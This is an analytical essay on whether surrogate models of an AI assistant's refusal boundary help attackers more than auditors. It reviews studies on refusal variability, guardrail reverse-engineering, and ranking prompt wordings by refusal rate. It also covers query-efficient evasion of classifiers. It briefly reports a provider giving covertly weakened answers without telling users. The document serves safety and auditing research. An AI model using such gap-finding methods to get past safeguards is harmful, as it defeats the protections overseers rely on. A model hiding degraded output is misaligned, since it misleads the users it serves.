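# Whether a learnable refusal boundary helps attackers more than auditors

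## Refusal boundaries, surrogates and the claim to be tested

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer most requests and refuse some. The division between the two is the assistant's refusal boundary. The company that runs the assistant, its provider, shapes the boundary through training and through the software it puts around the model. Users see the boundary only one response at a time, but anyone who collects enough responses can train a second model, a surrogate, to predict which requests the assistant will refuse.

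Auditors and attackers can both use a surrogate. An auditor is an outside party, such as a regulator or a university group, that measures how a system behaves to hold its provider to account. An attacker wants harmful help that the system should refuse. The claim to be tested is that attackers gain more from a surrogate than auditors do.

### Where refusals come from

Refusals in a deployed system have more than one source. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several safeguards on the GPT-6 Astra model: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with "threat disruption", which covers action against the accounts behind misuse.

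A model learns to refuse requests during post-training, the stage after it has learned to predict text. Developers train the model on requests paired with the responses they want, including refusals, and then adjust it further using ratings of its output. The model acquires a tendency to refuse certain things rather than a list of banned requests.

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller program that scores requests or responses for harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier layer that the AI company Anthropic built to guard its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While Sonnet 4.5 writes, a linear probe (a weighted sum over the model's internal activations) scores every exchange. This adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed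 the activations. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the request and response together. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45.

In a month-long trial on real traffic that ended on 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05%, so roughly one escalated exchange in 110 ended in a refusal. Anthropic's earlier system had flagged 0.38%. Testers then made some 198,000 attempts to get past the new system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one attack that worked on more than five of the eight target questions, and none that worked on all eight.

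Action against accounts targets people rather than single messages. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, describes automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would reveal. OpenAI also shifts the refusal boundary for accounts it rates as higher risk, refusing them a wider range of cybersecurity help, so two people can send the same words and get different treatment. A provider can also count the requests its system flags as forbidden and ban an account that sends too many.

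Someone with black-box access can only send requests and read answers, so they mostly cannot tell the layers apart, though some interfaces help. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers using one of Anthropic's models, explains that a classifier block and the model's own refusal both return the stop reason "refusal", but that a further field can name the classifier that fired. A block can also arrive halfway through an answer, and a less capable model then takes over if the developer has asked for it. Such a request counts as refused by Fable 5 but answered by the service as a whole, so anyone mapping the boundary has to decide in advance which of the two they are mapping.

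### The boundary as a probability

Many requests fall consistently on one side of the refusal boundary, but some do not. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words). A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Across the four models, 18–28% of prompts received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, where the output should hardly vary, 5–12% did, though some of this variation came from inconsistent labelling by the judge. Labels varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for questions about self-harm. Large commercial systems may well be more consistent.

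The boundary is better defined as a refusal probability r(x), the chance that the system refuses request x for a given kind of account on a given date. The date matters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" got its writer switched to a weaker model in June 2026, but the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. If a sharp boundary is needed, it is the set of requests with r(x) = 0.5.

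Someone with access to a model's internals can compute r(x) directly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) does this by adding up the probabilities the model gives to a fixed list of refusal phrases. An outsider has to estimate r(x) by sending the request n times and counting the refusals, with a standard error of the square root of r(1 − r)/n. For a request that the system refuses half the time, the error after 20 queries is still about 11 percentage points.

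### What a refusal is not

A system's refusal boundary separates the requests it refuses in practice from those it answers, and it can differ from the provider's written policy. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) write the policy as a function that equals 1 on requests a system should refuse and 0 on all others, and the trained model's behaviour as a probability that approximates it. The approximation can be poor. When they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse political manipulation, its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, but its refusal rate on a standard set of safe prompts that merely look dangerous also rose, from 2% to 74%. A false refusal is a refusal of a request the policy allows, and a gap is a harmful request, or a set of them, that the system answers. Both are disagreements between policy and boundary, and a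 surrogate trained only on responses learns the boundary without any information about which refusals are mistakes.

A model may refuse a request because it should not comply or because it cannot. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories under these two headings. "Should not" covers privacy, illegality and dangerous information, among others. "Cannot" covers a missing skill, a missing file, a question with a false premise, or an event after the model's training data ends. Some refusals are both. For example, a system that can't generate images has two reasons to decline a request for a gory picture. For safety purposes, only the "should not" refusals belong to the boundary, but the response often doesn't reveal the reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts and found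 that 23% of the refusals gave no reason.

A surrogate predicts only whether the system will answer a request, and an answer may not give an attacker harmful help. It may be vague, wrong or no more useful than a library book. Cunningham and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if it meets at least half as many items on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's answer would. They also found that disguising a request can make the answer worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another.

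Partial answers don't fit these definitions neatly, and researchers classify them differently. von Recum and colleagues count a partial decline as a refusal. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses four grades, then merges partial refusals with refusals and partial compliance with compliance. The choice affects the results in Larsen's data, where the average share of prompts that changed label was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when partial answers counted as answers, and 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

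Li and colleagues judge a response by what it delivers, because models sometimes say they refuse and then comply. That is a better basis for defining refusal here than what the response announces. Under this definition, a response that delivers a recognisable part of what the user asked for counts as an answer, and the harm in that part needs to be measured separately. The drawback is that an assistant that gave half an answer to every harmless question would show no false refusals.

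Safe answers to dangerous questions, by contrast, count as refusals. If someone asks how much of a common painkiller would kill, and the assistant gives the maximum dose on the packet and an emergency number, it has refused because it withheld what the user asked for, even though its reply may be the most useful one available. Li and colleagues found substantive alternative help of this kind in 39% of refusals. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI treats completing unsafe requests safely and avoiding unnecessary refusals as separate goals, but a yes-or-no label can't measure progress on the first.

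Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic released Fable 5 with a restriction on requests about building advanced AI models. The system still replied to these requests, but gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An outsider who labeled each response as a refusal or an answer would have recorded an answer every time, so the labels would not have revealed the restriction.

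### Surrogates, fidelity and a running example

Reuter and Schulze (2023) built an early surrogate in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. They collected ChatGPT's responses to thousands of questions and trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether ChatGPT would refuse. Like auditors, they were interested in bias and in who decides what the system may discuss. The classifier was right 76% of the time. That figure is the surrogate's fidelity, which is how often its predictions match what the target system does on a stated set of requests.

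Fidelity cannot reach 100% when the target sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same request, as Reuter and Schulze expected. If the target refuses request x with probability r(x), a surrogate that gives a fixed verdict on x can match a fresh response with a probability of at most r(x) or 1 − r(x), whichever is larger. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of Larsen's models, a single response agreed with the majority of the 20 responses only 92.5% of the time, so even a perfect copy of the majority verdict would miss about one response in 13.

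Fidelity also depends heavily on how common refusals are in the test set. If an assistant wrongly refuses 100 of 1,000 harmless medical questions, a surrogate that always predicts the assistant will answer has 90% fidelity but is worthless, because it finds none of the refusals. In Anthropic's trial, the classifiers flagged 0.05% of exchanges, so a surrogate that always predicted "not flagged" would have matched their decisions 99.95% of the time.

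The assistant is invented, but Anthropic faced this problem with Fable 5, which it launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including a margin of questions that were very likely harmless. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, and users were expected to notice the difference in everyday matters such as understanding symptoms or reading lab results.

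The 10% refusal rate can arise in different ways. The assistant might always refuse the same 100 questions, most of them about drug doses, or it might refuse each question at random one time in ten. An auditor who sends each question once will count about 100 refusals in both cases. But if the refusals are random, a surrogate has no pattern to learn, and a patient who asks again will usually get an answer. The running example assumes that the refusals cluster.

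The auditor of this assistant wants to know how high the false-refusal rate is, which topics and patients it affects, and whether it is improving, all of which depend on many requests. An attacker doesn't need to know how the assistant handles drug-dose questions in general and needs only one gap that yields harmful help of good quality, preferably found before the provider notices the search.

### The argument in four premises

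Anthropic's reason for hiding the restriction on Fable 5 was a version of the claim under test. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," the company explained in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. Hidden ones could ship sooner. In the same statement Anthropic called this the wrong tradeoff and made the restriction visible. The worry behind it deserves a fuller statement:

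1. Someone with only black-box access can learn a useful copy of the refusal boundary from the system's answers.
2. The copy gives attackers something they could not get as cheaply in another way.
3. The copy gives auditors less that they could not get in another way.
4. No arrangement gives auditors the benefit of the copy and denies it to attackers.

If all four hold, a learnable boundary helps attackers more than auditors, and choosing who gets the surrogate cannot change that. The comparison is between what the surrogate adds for each group, so it might be extremely useful to attackers and still add nothing if they already had something as good.

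The premise that a useful copy can be learned would be false if surrogates did little better than a baseline that always predicts an answer, even with as many queries as an outsider could afford. It would also fail in practice if the boundary changed faster than anyone could copy it, or if providers closed outsiders' accounts before they could collect enough responses. Usefulness has to be judged separately for auditors and attackers, since a copy good enough to show an auditor that drug-dose questions are often refused may be far too coarse to point an attacker to a gap.

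Attackers can also look for gaps without a surrogate, by trying requests on the target itself. If this finds gaps for the same money and with the same number of flagged queries as using a surrogate, the second premise is false. Larsen's figures give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Among the prompts that a model answered in full at least once in 20 runs, the median expected number of tries before a full answer was two, few enough for an attacker to manage without a surrogate. However, those were small open models with no provider watching, and a surrogate might still be worth using where each failed try puts an account at risk. The premise would also be false if the gaps a surrogate predicts did not exist on the target, or yielded useless answers.

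Auditors also have an easy alternative to a surrogate, which is to send a sample of questions and count the refusals. If the refusal rate is 10%, sending 1,000 harmless medical questions once each will estimate it to within about two percentage points. The third premise is false if a surrogate gives auditors benefits they need that counting can't, and if these are worth at least as much as what attackers gain. Such benefits might include predictions for questions nobody has yet sent and a lasting record of where the boundary stood on a certain date. The two sides' gains have no common unit, because wrongly refusing a patient and letting an attacker succeed are different kinds of harm. Someone who thinks the attacker's success is far worse will accept the premise on weaker evidence.

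The last premise is that no workable arrangement exists, so a single one would refute it. A provider might let vetted auditors query a surrogate on site without taking a copy away. Providers already treat outsiders differently according to who they are; OpenAI, for example, sets a stricter boundary for higher-risk accounts. It is harder to say whether they can do so reliably enough, since an attacker who passes for an auditor gets the auditor's access.

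## How closely refusal boundaries have been copied

Researchers were copying machine-learning models through their public interfaces years before ChatGPT. This practice, called model extraction, is a good reason to take the first premise seriously, since a refusal boundary is also something a system computes from its input. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues extracted models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's prediction services.

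Their method is easiest to follow for logistic regression, which multiplies each of an input's d numbers x by a weight w, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b))). Amazon's service returned p along with its verdict. Since ln(p/(1 − p)) equals w·x + b, each query gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 queries are usually enough to solve for them. Copying one model took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying another took 1,485 queries. Decision trees on BigML required a different technique and up to 4,013 queries. All four copies agreed with their targets on every input the researchers tested.

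Each query to a chat assistant yields a single label, refused or answered, with no measure of how close the assistant came to refusing. Anyone copying a refusal boundary therefore has to work from labels alone. When Tramèr and colleagues did this, they could still match several kinds of model on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries as when they had the models' probabilities.

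Choosing queries well reduces the number needed. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that extraction closely resembles active learning, in which a learner picks the examples it wants labelled. Suppose a medical assistant answers questions about a painkiller up to some dose between 0 and 4,000 mg and refuses above it. An outsider can ask about 2,000 mg, discard the half of the range that can't contain the cutoff, and repeat. Ten questions narrow the cutoff to a range of about 4 mg. With doses picked at random, the same precision would take around 2,000 questions. In general, if ε is the error allowed, the number of queries grows with log(1/ε) when the learner chooses them and with 1/ε when they are random.

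Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that nine cents' worth of Amazon queries (about 900 at the price they list) would extract most linear classifiers. If the service randomly altered its answers at a fixed rate, the cost rose to $3.65, or about 36,500 queries.

These savings depend on knowing the general shape of the boundary in advance. Requests in ordinary language don't lie along a line with one switch point, and nobody knows what family of functions a large model's refusals belong to. Randomness is also a bigger problem here than in the Amazon case, because the search sends most of its queries to places where the refusal probability r(x) is close to one half, where a single answer reveals almost nothing about which side the request is on. Mapping the boundary for doses of one drug might therefore take few queries, but we can't infer from that how many it would take to map everything else.

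### Predicting refusals from the question alone

In 2023, Reuter and Schulze's surrogate model correctly predicted whether ChatGPT would comply with a question 76% of the time. They tested it on about 400 Quora questions that the site had classed as sincere and 600 it had classed as insincere, meaning that the writer wanted to shock or to make a point. ChatGPT complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones, or about 69% overall, so a surrogate that always predicted compliance would have been right about 69% of the time. The trained surrogate made between a fifth and a quarter fewer errors than that.

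That gain is real but small. The classifier that produced the training labels recognised refusals in ChatGPT's responses with 96.5% accuracy, so the labels were not the main obstacle. Reuter and Schulze used it to label responses to 10,000 further questions, then trained three kinds of surrogate to predict those labels from the questions. The best was BERT, a language model that takes account of context, but a logistic regression that only weighed words and short phrases came within two percentage points of it, at 73.9%. In the logistic regression, the strongest predictors of refusal included "trump", "girls", "indians", "muslims" and "stupid", while "what are" predicted an answer. The surrogate had learned which subjects were more likely to be refused, but it was much less successful at separating acceptable from unacceptable questions on the same subject.

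Part of the shortfall may come from how the researchers defined refusal. They included responses in which ChatGPT contradicted a presupposition of the question, or disowned an answer and then gave it anyway. These made up 82 of the 646 refusals in their full hand-labelled set, and they may be hard to predict from the question's wording. The researchers also doubted that they had reached the ceiling set by ChatGPT's randomness, and they expected more training data to help.

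### Copies of commercial safeguards

Two years later, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) reported much higher figures for ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*. They trained a surrogate, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on either 3,600 prompts from a collection of jailbreaks, which are written to get past a model's refusals, or 4,200 from a collection of prompt injections, which are meant to override a model's instructions. They kept 400 and 800 prompts, respectively, for testing. The queries to each target cost less than $85.

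The main result is a "rule matching rate" above 0.92, which measures how well the surrogate's choices fit the target's values on a multiple-choice test covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. None of the questions call for a refusal, so two models trained on similar text could agree on most of them and still refuse quite different requests.

The more relevant test used the prompt collections, where the surrogate had to tell malicious prompts from benign ones. It was 84% to 90% accurate, depending on the target and the collection. Yao and colleagues also report precision (the share of flagged prompts that were malicious) and recall (the share of malicious prompts that the surrogate flagged). Together, the three figures imply that half the test prompts were malicious, so guessing would have scored 50%. They also imply that, on the jailbreak collection, the copy of ChatGPT caught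 170 of 200 malicious prompts and wrongly flagged 10 of 200 benign ones. The copy of DeepSeek caught 147 and wrongly flagged 12.

Even this score doesn't measure fidelity, because the labels "malicious" and "benign" come from the prompt collections, and a target doesn't always refuse malicious prompts or answer benign ones. If ChatGPT answered 20 of the malicious prompts, a perfect copy of it would be marked wrong on all 20, and a surrogate with a perfect score would have mispredicted ChatGPT on those 20. A good score does show that the surrogate can recognise attacks, which is useful.

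The remaining measure is the toxicity of the responses, which three other models scored, with lower scores meaning safer output. On the jailbreak collection, one of these judges gave ChatGPT 0.025 and its copy 0.201, about eight times as much. The two older extraction methods tested did worse than the copy, with a best score of 0.254. On the injection prompts, the gap was far narrower, with 0.164 for ChatGPT and 0.219 for the copy, and a second judge scored the copy as safer than ChatGPT.

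Average scores of this kind can match even when the two systems disagree about every prompt. This would happen if ChatGPT responded harmfully only to the odd-numbered prompts and the surrogate only to the even-numbered ones. The training method also makes it doubtful that the surrogate copied ChatGPT's refusal boundary. In the more successful version, ChatGPT graded the surrogate's responses, and the surrogate learned to earn higher grades. It was therefore learning what ChatGPT rates as a safe response, which may differ from the standard ChatGPT uses to refuse requests.

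The surrogates were fairly accurate on unfamiliar material, scoring 80–87% when trained on one collection and tested on the other. Yao and colleagues warn that a copy could help attackers plan, but they did not measure any attack that used one.

They also describe their target as a guardrail, a filter outside the model, although they queried the whole system. Outsiders may be able to tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal better than the wording of refusals would suggest. *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) distinguished the two on unseen prompts with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 98%.

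### Close to the boundary

Most requests are easy to predict because they lie far from the refusal boundary, so a test made up of plainly harmless and plainly harmful prompts gives little evidence of how precisely anyone has located the boundary. Two studies examined requests closer to it.

One way to predict a refusal is to ask the model whether it will refuse. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, four models predicted whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. Accuracy was 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B, 88.9% for GPT-5.2, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone with black-box access can request such predictions, though each one requires a query to the provider's system.

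The requests came in five levels of harm, and most of this accuracy could come from recognising the level. The study reports refusal rates of 0.3% at level 3, which held a third of the requests, and 57% at level 4, which held a sixth. If models answered almost everything below level 3 and refused almost everything at level 5, a surrogate that always predicted an answer would score about 74%. One that predicted refusal at levels 4 and 5 and an answer elsewhere would score about 93%, as well as Sonnet 4 did. Within level 4, though, the models' predictions did add information beyond the harm level. Any fixed verdict would be wrong on at least 43% of those requests, while Sonnet 4 was wrong on 20.7%.

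Llama scored low for a different reason. It predicted refusal far too often, and was right about only 68.7% of the requests it reliably answered. The study separates this bias from sensitivity (d′), the distance in standard deviations between the model's signals for requests it will refuse and requests it will answer. Llama's d′ was 3.29, slightly above Sonnet 4.5's. If both signals follow bell curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, an unbiased predictor with that sensitivity would be right about 95% of the time. Someone copying the boundary could in principle use a few hundred of Llama's real responses to shift the threshold and close much of the gap to that figure.

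Near the boundary, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%. A request counted as near the boundary if the model refused it in 20–40% or 60–80% of tries. Each request had only about three tries, one for the original wording and one for each of two paraphrases, so in practice the model refused once or twice out of three. Giving all three wordings the same verdict would be right two times in three at best. The Claude models did better than that, at 75–79%, so they could sometimes tell which wording would change the outcome. GPT-5.2 was right about two-thirds of the time, and Llama was at or below that level.

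The small number of tries also undermines the study's conclusion that true ambiguity is rare. The study based this on finding hardly any requests with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But with three tries, the rate can only be zero, one third, two thirds or one, so that range would have been almost empty however ambiguous the requests were.

In *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025) sampled much more densely. They produced 75 wordings of each of 80 harmful questions and sent every wording 20 times to GPT-4o mini, a Qwen model and Llama 3 8B, which gave them 120,000 answers per target. They then fine-tuned a surrogate, also Llama 3 8B, to pick which of two wordings of the same question had the higher rate. They trained it on 60 of the questions and tested it on the other 20.

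For refusals, the surrogate ranked the pairs correctly 79% of the time for Qwen and 91% for both GPT-4o mini and Llama, where guessing would score 50%. For harmful output, it was correct 69% of the time for GPT-4o mini, 73% for Qwen and 79% for Llama. The Llama result deserves some caution because the surrogate and target began as versions of the same model, which makes this surrogate similar to those that researchers build from a model's own weights.

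The scores also depend on how Zhang and colleagues defined refusal and harmful output. They counted any response of 300 characters or fewer as a refusal. A longer reply that withheld what the user asked for and offered safe help instead would count as an answer, so the surrogate learned to predict short refusals specifically. For harmful output, another model judged each longer response three times, and a single "unsafe" verdict was enough to label it harmful. The researchers suggest that scores for harmful output were lower because this judgement is subjective.

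They dropped pairs whose rates differed by less than 20 percentage points, which makes the test easier because the closest calls are missing. They had a sound reason, since with 20 samples per wording, the difference between two rates near one half has a standard error of about 16 points, and the data could not have shown which wording in a close pair truly had the higher rate. Some of the remaining pairs must also be in the wrong order, and a surrogate that ranked them correctly would have been marked wrong.

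What the surrogate learned applied mostly to cases close to its training data. It was right about harmful output more than 99% of the time on new pairings of wordings from that data, 83–84% on new wordings of familiar questions, and 69–79% on new questions. Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict the rates directly, without comparing pairs, but reached only about 60%. They attribute this to differences between topics, since a rate that is high for one subject would be low for another. A ranking alone can't place the refusal boundary, because knowing that a system refuses one wording more often than another doesn't show whether it refuses either of them most of the time.

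### How much the copier already knew

A copy can be accurate because of the data its maker already had. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) raised this objection to model extraction in general in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*. They trained copies on varying shares of the target's own training data, labeled by the target. When the target was an image classifier with 95.5% accuracy, a copy trained on 10% of the data reached 79.2%, and one trained on half reached 92.1%. Adding images from other sources helped copiers who had little of the original data, but those who had half of it gained at most 1.4 percentage points. A copier with no data needed about 20 million queries.

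They then replaced the target's labels with the true labels that came with the data, and the copies were equally good. The target had supplied only labels, which the copier might have bought more cheaply from human annotators.

Much of this also applies to refusals. Public collections of harmful prompts come with labels, and open models already refuse many of the same things as commercial ones. Yao and colleagues used both. Their Llama surrogate could presumably tell many malicious prompts from benign ones before it saw any ChatGPT responses, and the 84–90% includes that prior ability. Comparing the surrogate with older extraction methods doesn't show how much of the result was prior ability, because those methods also learned from the target. A better control would be the same surrogate trained only on the public labels, with both versions tested against ChatGPT's actual refusals.

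The objection is weaker when the goal is to reproduce a target's exact behaviour, which Shafran and colleagues explicitly excluded from their study. They measured how well the copies did the target's job. Human annotators can say whether a photograph shows a dog, but only ChatGPT's responses can show whether it will refuse a given question.

Later work also suggests that missing data is less of a barrier than it seemed. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained 180 copies of each of three image classifiers, using labels only and between 1,000 and 45,000 queries. Some copies were trained on images from an image generator instead of real ones. These copies did about as well as those from earlier attacks without data, with roughly a hundredth of the queries. The generator had itself learned from real images, but anyone can use such a generator, just as anyone can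 have a language model write plausible requests.

In the same experiments, the copies matched their targets much better on images that the target had classified correctly than on images it had misclassified. Many models can learn the patterns that lead to a correct label, but a mistake is often specific to one model. In a refusal boundary, the mistakes are false refusals and harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, which are what auditors and attackers want to find. If the result also holds for language models, a copy will match its target best on the requests where the target's behavior is easiest to guess without a copy.

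The objection may not hold in full. The classifiers were 92–97% accurate, and the few errors of such a model probably follow little pattern. But providers also make mistakes with a clear pattern, such as Fable 5's original block on biology questions, which a surrogate could have learned from a few dozen responses. The ranking results of Zhang and colleagues also count against the objection, because a general sense of what is harmful wouldn't separate two wordings of the same harmful question. The surrogate must have learned something about how models react to wording. It is unclear whether that was specific to the target, since the researchers trained and tested each surrogate on the same system. A surrogate trained on Qwen's answers might rank GPT-4o mini's almost as well.

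### What "learnable" has meant so far

The scores are easier to compare next to what a copier could get without learning anything.

| Study | Requests | Prediction | Score | Score without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuter and Schulze | Quora questions, over half of them provocative | Will ChatGPT refuse? | 76% | about 69% |
| Yao and colleagues | Jailbreaks, injections and benign prompts | Is the prompt malicious? | 84–90% | 50% |
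| *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* | Requests at five levels of harm | Will this model itself refuse? | 80–96% | about 74% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pairs of wordings of one harmful question | Which draws more short refusals? | 79–91% | 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pairs of wordings of one harmful question | Which draws more harmful output? | 69–79% | 50% |

Only the first row measures how closely a separate surrogate matches a commercial assistant's refusals, and it is the oldest and weakest result. The higher scores are for related tasks. They make it likely that a modern surrogate would beat 76% on the same Quora questions, but they don't indicate by how much.

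The selection of requests is also narrow, since nearly all are harmful, provocative or written to test a safeguard. An auditor of the invented medical assistant would care about harmless questions, and the nearest evidence on those comes from about 400 sincere Quora questions. ChatGPT refused about 7% of them, which leaves fewer than 30 refusals to learn from or test against.

The medical assistant refuses 100 of 1,000 harmless questions. Suppose that 80 of these refusals fall among 120 questions about drug doses and the other 20 are scattered over the remaining 880. A surrogate that predicts refusal for every drug-dose question would be wrong about 40 dose questions and 20 others. Its fidelity would be 94%, only four points above that of a surrogate that always predicts an answer, yet it would find 80 of the 100 refusals, which is one reason average accuracy can mislead. Learning the rule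 would take few queries, since a random sample of 200 questions would contain about 24 on doses, with about 16 refusals, and about 176 on other topics, with about four refusals.

Working out which 40 dose questions the assistant does answer would be much harder. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used 1,500 answers per question and got a ranking that was right about four times in five or better on new questions, excluding the closest pairs. They also sent tens of thousands of harmful requests, which an outsider could do only if the provider took no action.

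A copy also becomes outdated when the original boundary changes. A surrogate trained on Fable 5's responses in July 2026 would have kept predicting a block for almost every biology question after Anthropic's August update lifted most of those blocks.

The first premise therefore holds at a coarse level. With a few thousand queries and less than $100, an outsider can probably learn which subjects and obvious kinds of attack a system tends to refuse, although much of this may be knowable without querying the system. The evidence suggests that an outsider can also rank different wordings of a harmful question by how likely the system is to refuse them, but at far greater expense. Nobody in these studies predicted actual refusal rates well on new questions, and an attacker would need to come close to doing so to find an individual gap using the learned boundary.

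## Why finding one gap differs from mapping the boundary

An auditor who wants to know how often an assistant refuses harmful requests can't establish or refute a refusal rate from a single response, because the rate depends on every request in some collection and on how often each one occurs. An attacker wants to find a gap, and one request can show that a gap exists and where it is, however rare requests like it are.

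A surrogate can match an assistant's behavior on almost every request and still be useless for finding gaps. Suppose the medical assistant receives 10,000 harmful requests and answers 50 of them, so gaps make up 0.5%. A surrogate that always predicts refusal has 99.5% fidelity. It estimates the refusal rate at 100%, half a percentage point too high, which is close enough for an auditor who is comparing several assistants or tracking one over time. It would badly mislead an auditor interested in the gap rate, which it estimates at zero. It also doesn't help an attacker, because it never identifies a request worth trying.

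A less accurate surrogate could help the attacker much more. Suppose one predicts an answer for 500 of the requests, and 25 of those are real gaps. It is wrong about the other 475 and about the 25 gaps it missed, so its fidelity is only 95%, and it makes gaps look ten times as common as they are. But an attacker who tries its suggestions will find a gap about once in 20 tries, rather than once in 200 by picking at random. Most of the scores researchers have reported for surrogates are averages over a whole test set, so they don't measure how much a surrogate would help someone look for gaps.

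Computer scientists call the attacker's task evasion, which means finding one input that a filter should catch but doesn't. Reconstruction means learning the whole boundary closely enough to predict the filter's decision on any input. Researchers worked out how the two tasks differ in difficulty for spam filters and network intrusion detectors long before chat assistants existed.

### Evading a spam filter

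Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer who can send test emails to an account behind a filter and see which ones arrive. They represented each email as a list of features, such as whether it contains each word in a dictionary. The spammer starts with one email that the filter blocks and one that it passes.

Getting something past the filter is trivial, since a note about lunch would pass, but the note wouldn't sell anything. Lowd and Meek therefore gave each email x a cost, which measures how far it departs from the spammer's ideal email x*:

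a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among emails that the filter passes. If each changed word costs 1 and the spammer must change at least 10 words to get through, the minimal adversarial cost is 10. Near-optimal evasion means finding an email that passes and costs at most 1 + ε times this minimum. With ε = 0.1, a passing email with 11 changed words would qualify.

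This definition does not depend on how common any email is, and Lowd and Meek said that the spammer's goal is not to learn the entire boundary. One of their results shows how much harder learning the boundary can be than finding an email that passes. The filter in question adds up a weight for each word present and blocks the email if the total passes a threshold. Working out whether a given word can ever change the filter's verdict is NP-complete, even for someone who knows all the weights, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Yet their algorithm always finds an email that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of queries it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features.

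They tried the algorithm on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, each with almost 290,000 features. When the spammer could change any of 1,000 words, the median run took between 9,000 and 25,000 queries, depending on the filter and the word list, which is far fewer than the number of features. More than half of the resulting emails needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and none needed more than 50% more. A list of 23,000 words raised the median to 119,000 queries for one filter and 261,000 for the other.

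Those figures leave out the runs that failed at the start, 16% for one filter and 28% for the other. In those runs, the spammer swapped words between the two starting emails, but the verdict never changed.

### When one side of the boundary is convex

Lowd and Meek's spammer reconstructed the boundary of some filters before using it to evade them. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that this step is unnecessary for a much larger family of filters, those with a convex region on one side of the boundary. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. When costs add up as in Lowd and Meek's formula, near-optimal evasion of these filters takes polynomially many queries, while reconstructing the boundary can take exponentially many.

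The argument is simplest when the set of blocked emails is convex. If emails have just two features and the ideal email is at the origin, the emails that differ from it by a total of 10 units form a diamond with corners at (10, 0), (0, 10), (−10, 0) and (0, −10). At each corner, only one feature differs from the ideal email. Every other point on the diamond lies on a straight line between two neighbouring corners. For example, (4, 6) is four-tenths of the way from (0, 10) to (10, 0), so if the filter blocks both of those corners, it must also block (4, 6) because the blocked set is convex.

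Therefore, if all four corners are blocked, nothing costing 10 or less gets through. If a corner passes, the attacker has a way through at a cost of 10. Either way, the attacker doesn't need to test any other email at that cost. With D features, the diamond has 2D corners, two on each axis, so searching along the axes is enough.

What remains is a search for the right cost. The attacker begins with a cost at which something is known to pass and a lower cost at which nothing does. If G is the ratio between them, the number of steps needed is

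L = log₂(log₂ G / log₂(1 + ε)), rounded up.

With a starting ratio of 16 and a tolerance of 10%, the search takes five steps. Each step tests the geometric mean of the two costs, which replaces the ratio with its square root, so 16 becomes 4, then 2, 1.41, 1.19 and finally 1.09, which is within the tolerance. With 100 features there are 200 directions to test at each step, so the whole search takes at most 1,000 queries. It usually takes fewer, because the attacker can stop testing a cost as soon as one corner passes. Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer than 100 queries.

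Mapping the whole boundary is much harder than finding one gap. Goyal and Rademacher (2009), in *Learning convex bodies is hard*, proved that learning a convex region in d dimensions, one for each feature, can take at least 2^(c√(d/δ)) queries, where δ is the error allowed and c is a constant. They didn't work out c, so the formula gives no figure for 100 features, but quadrupling the number of features squares the bound.

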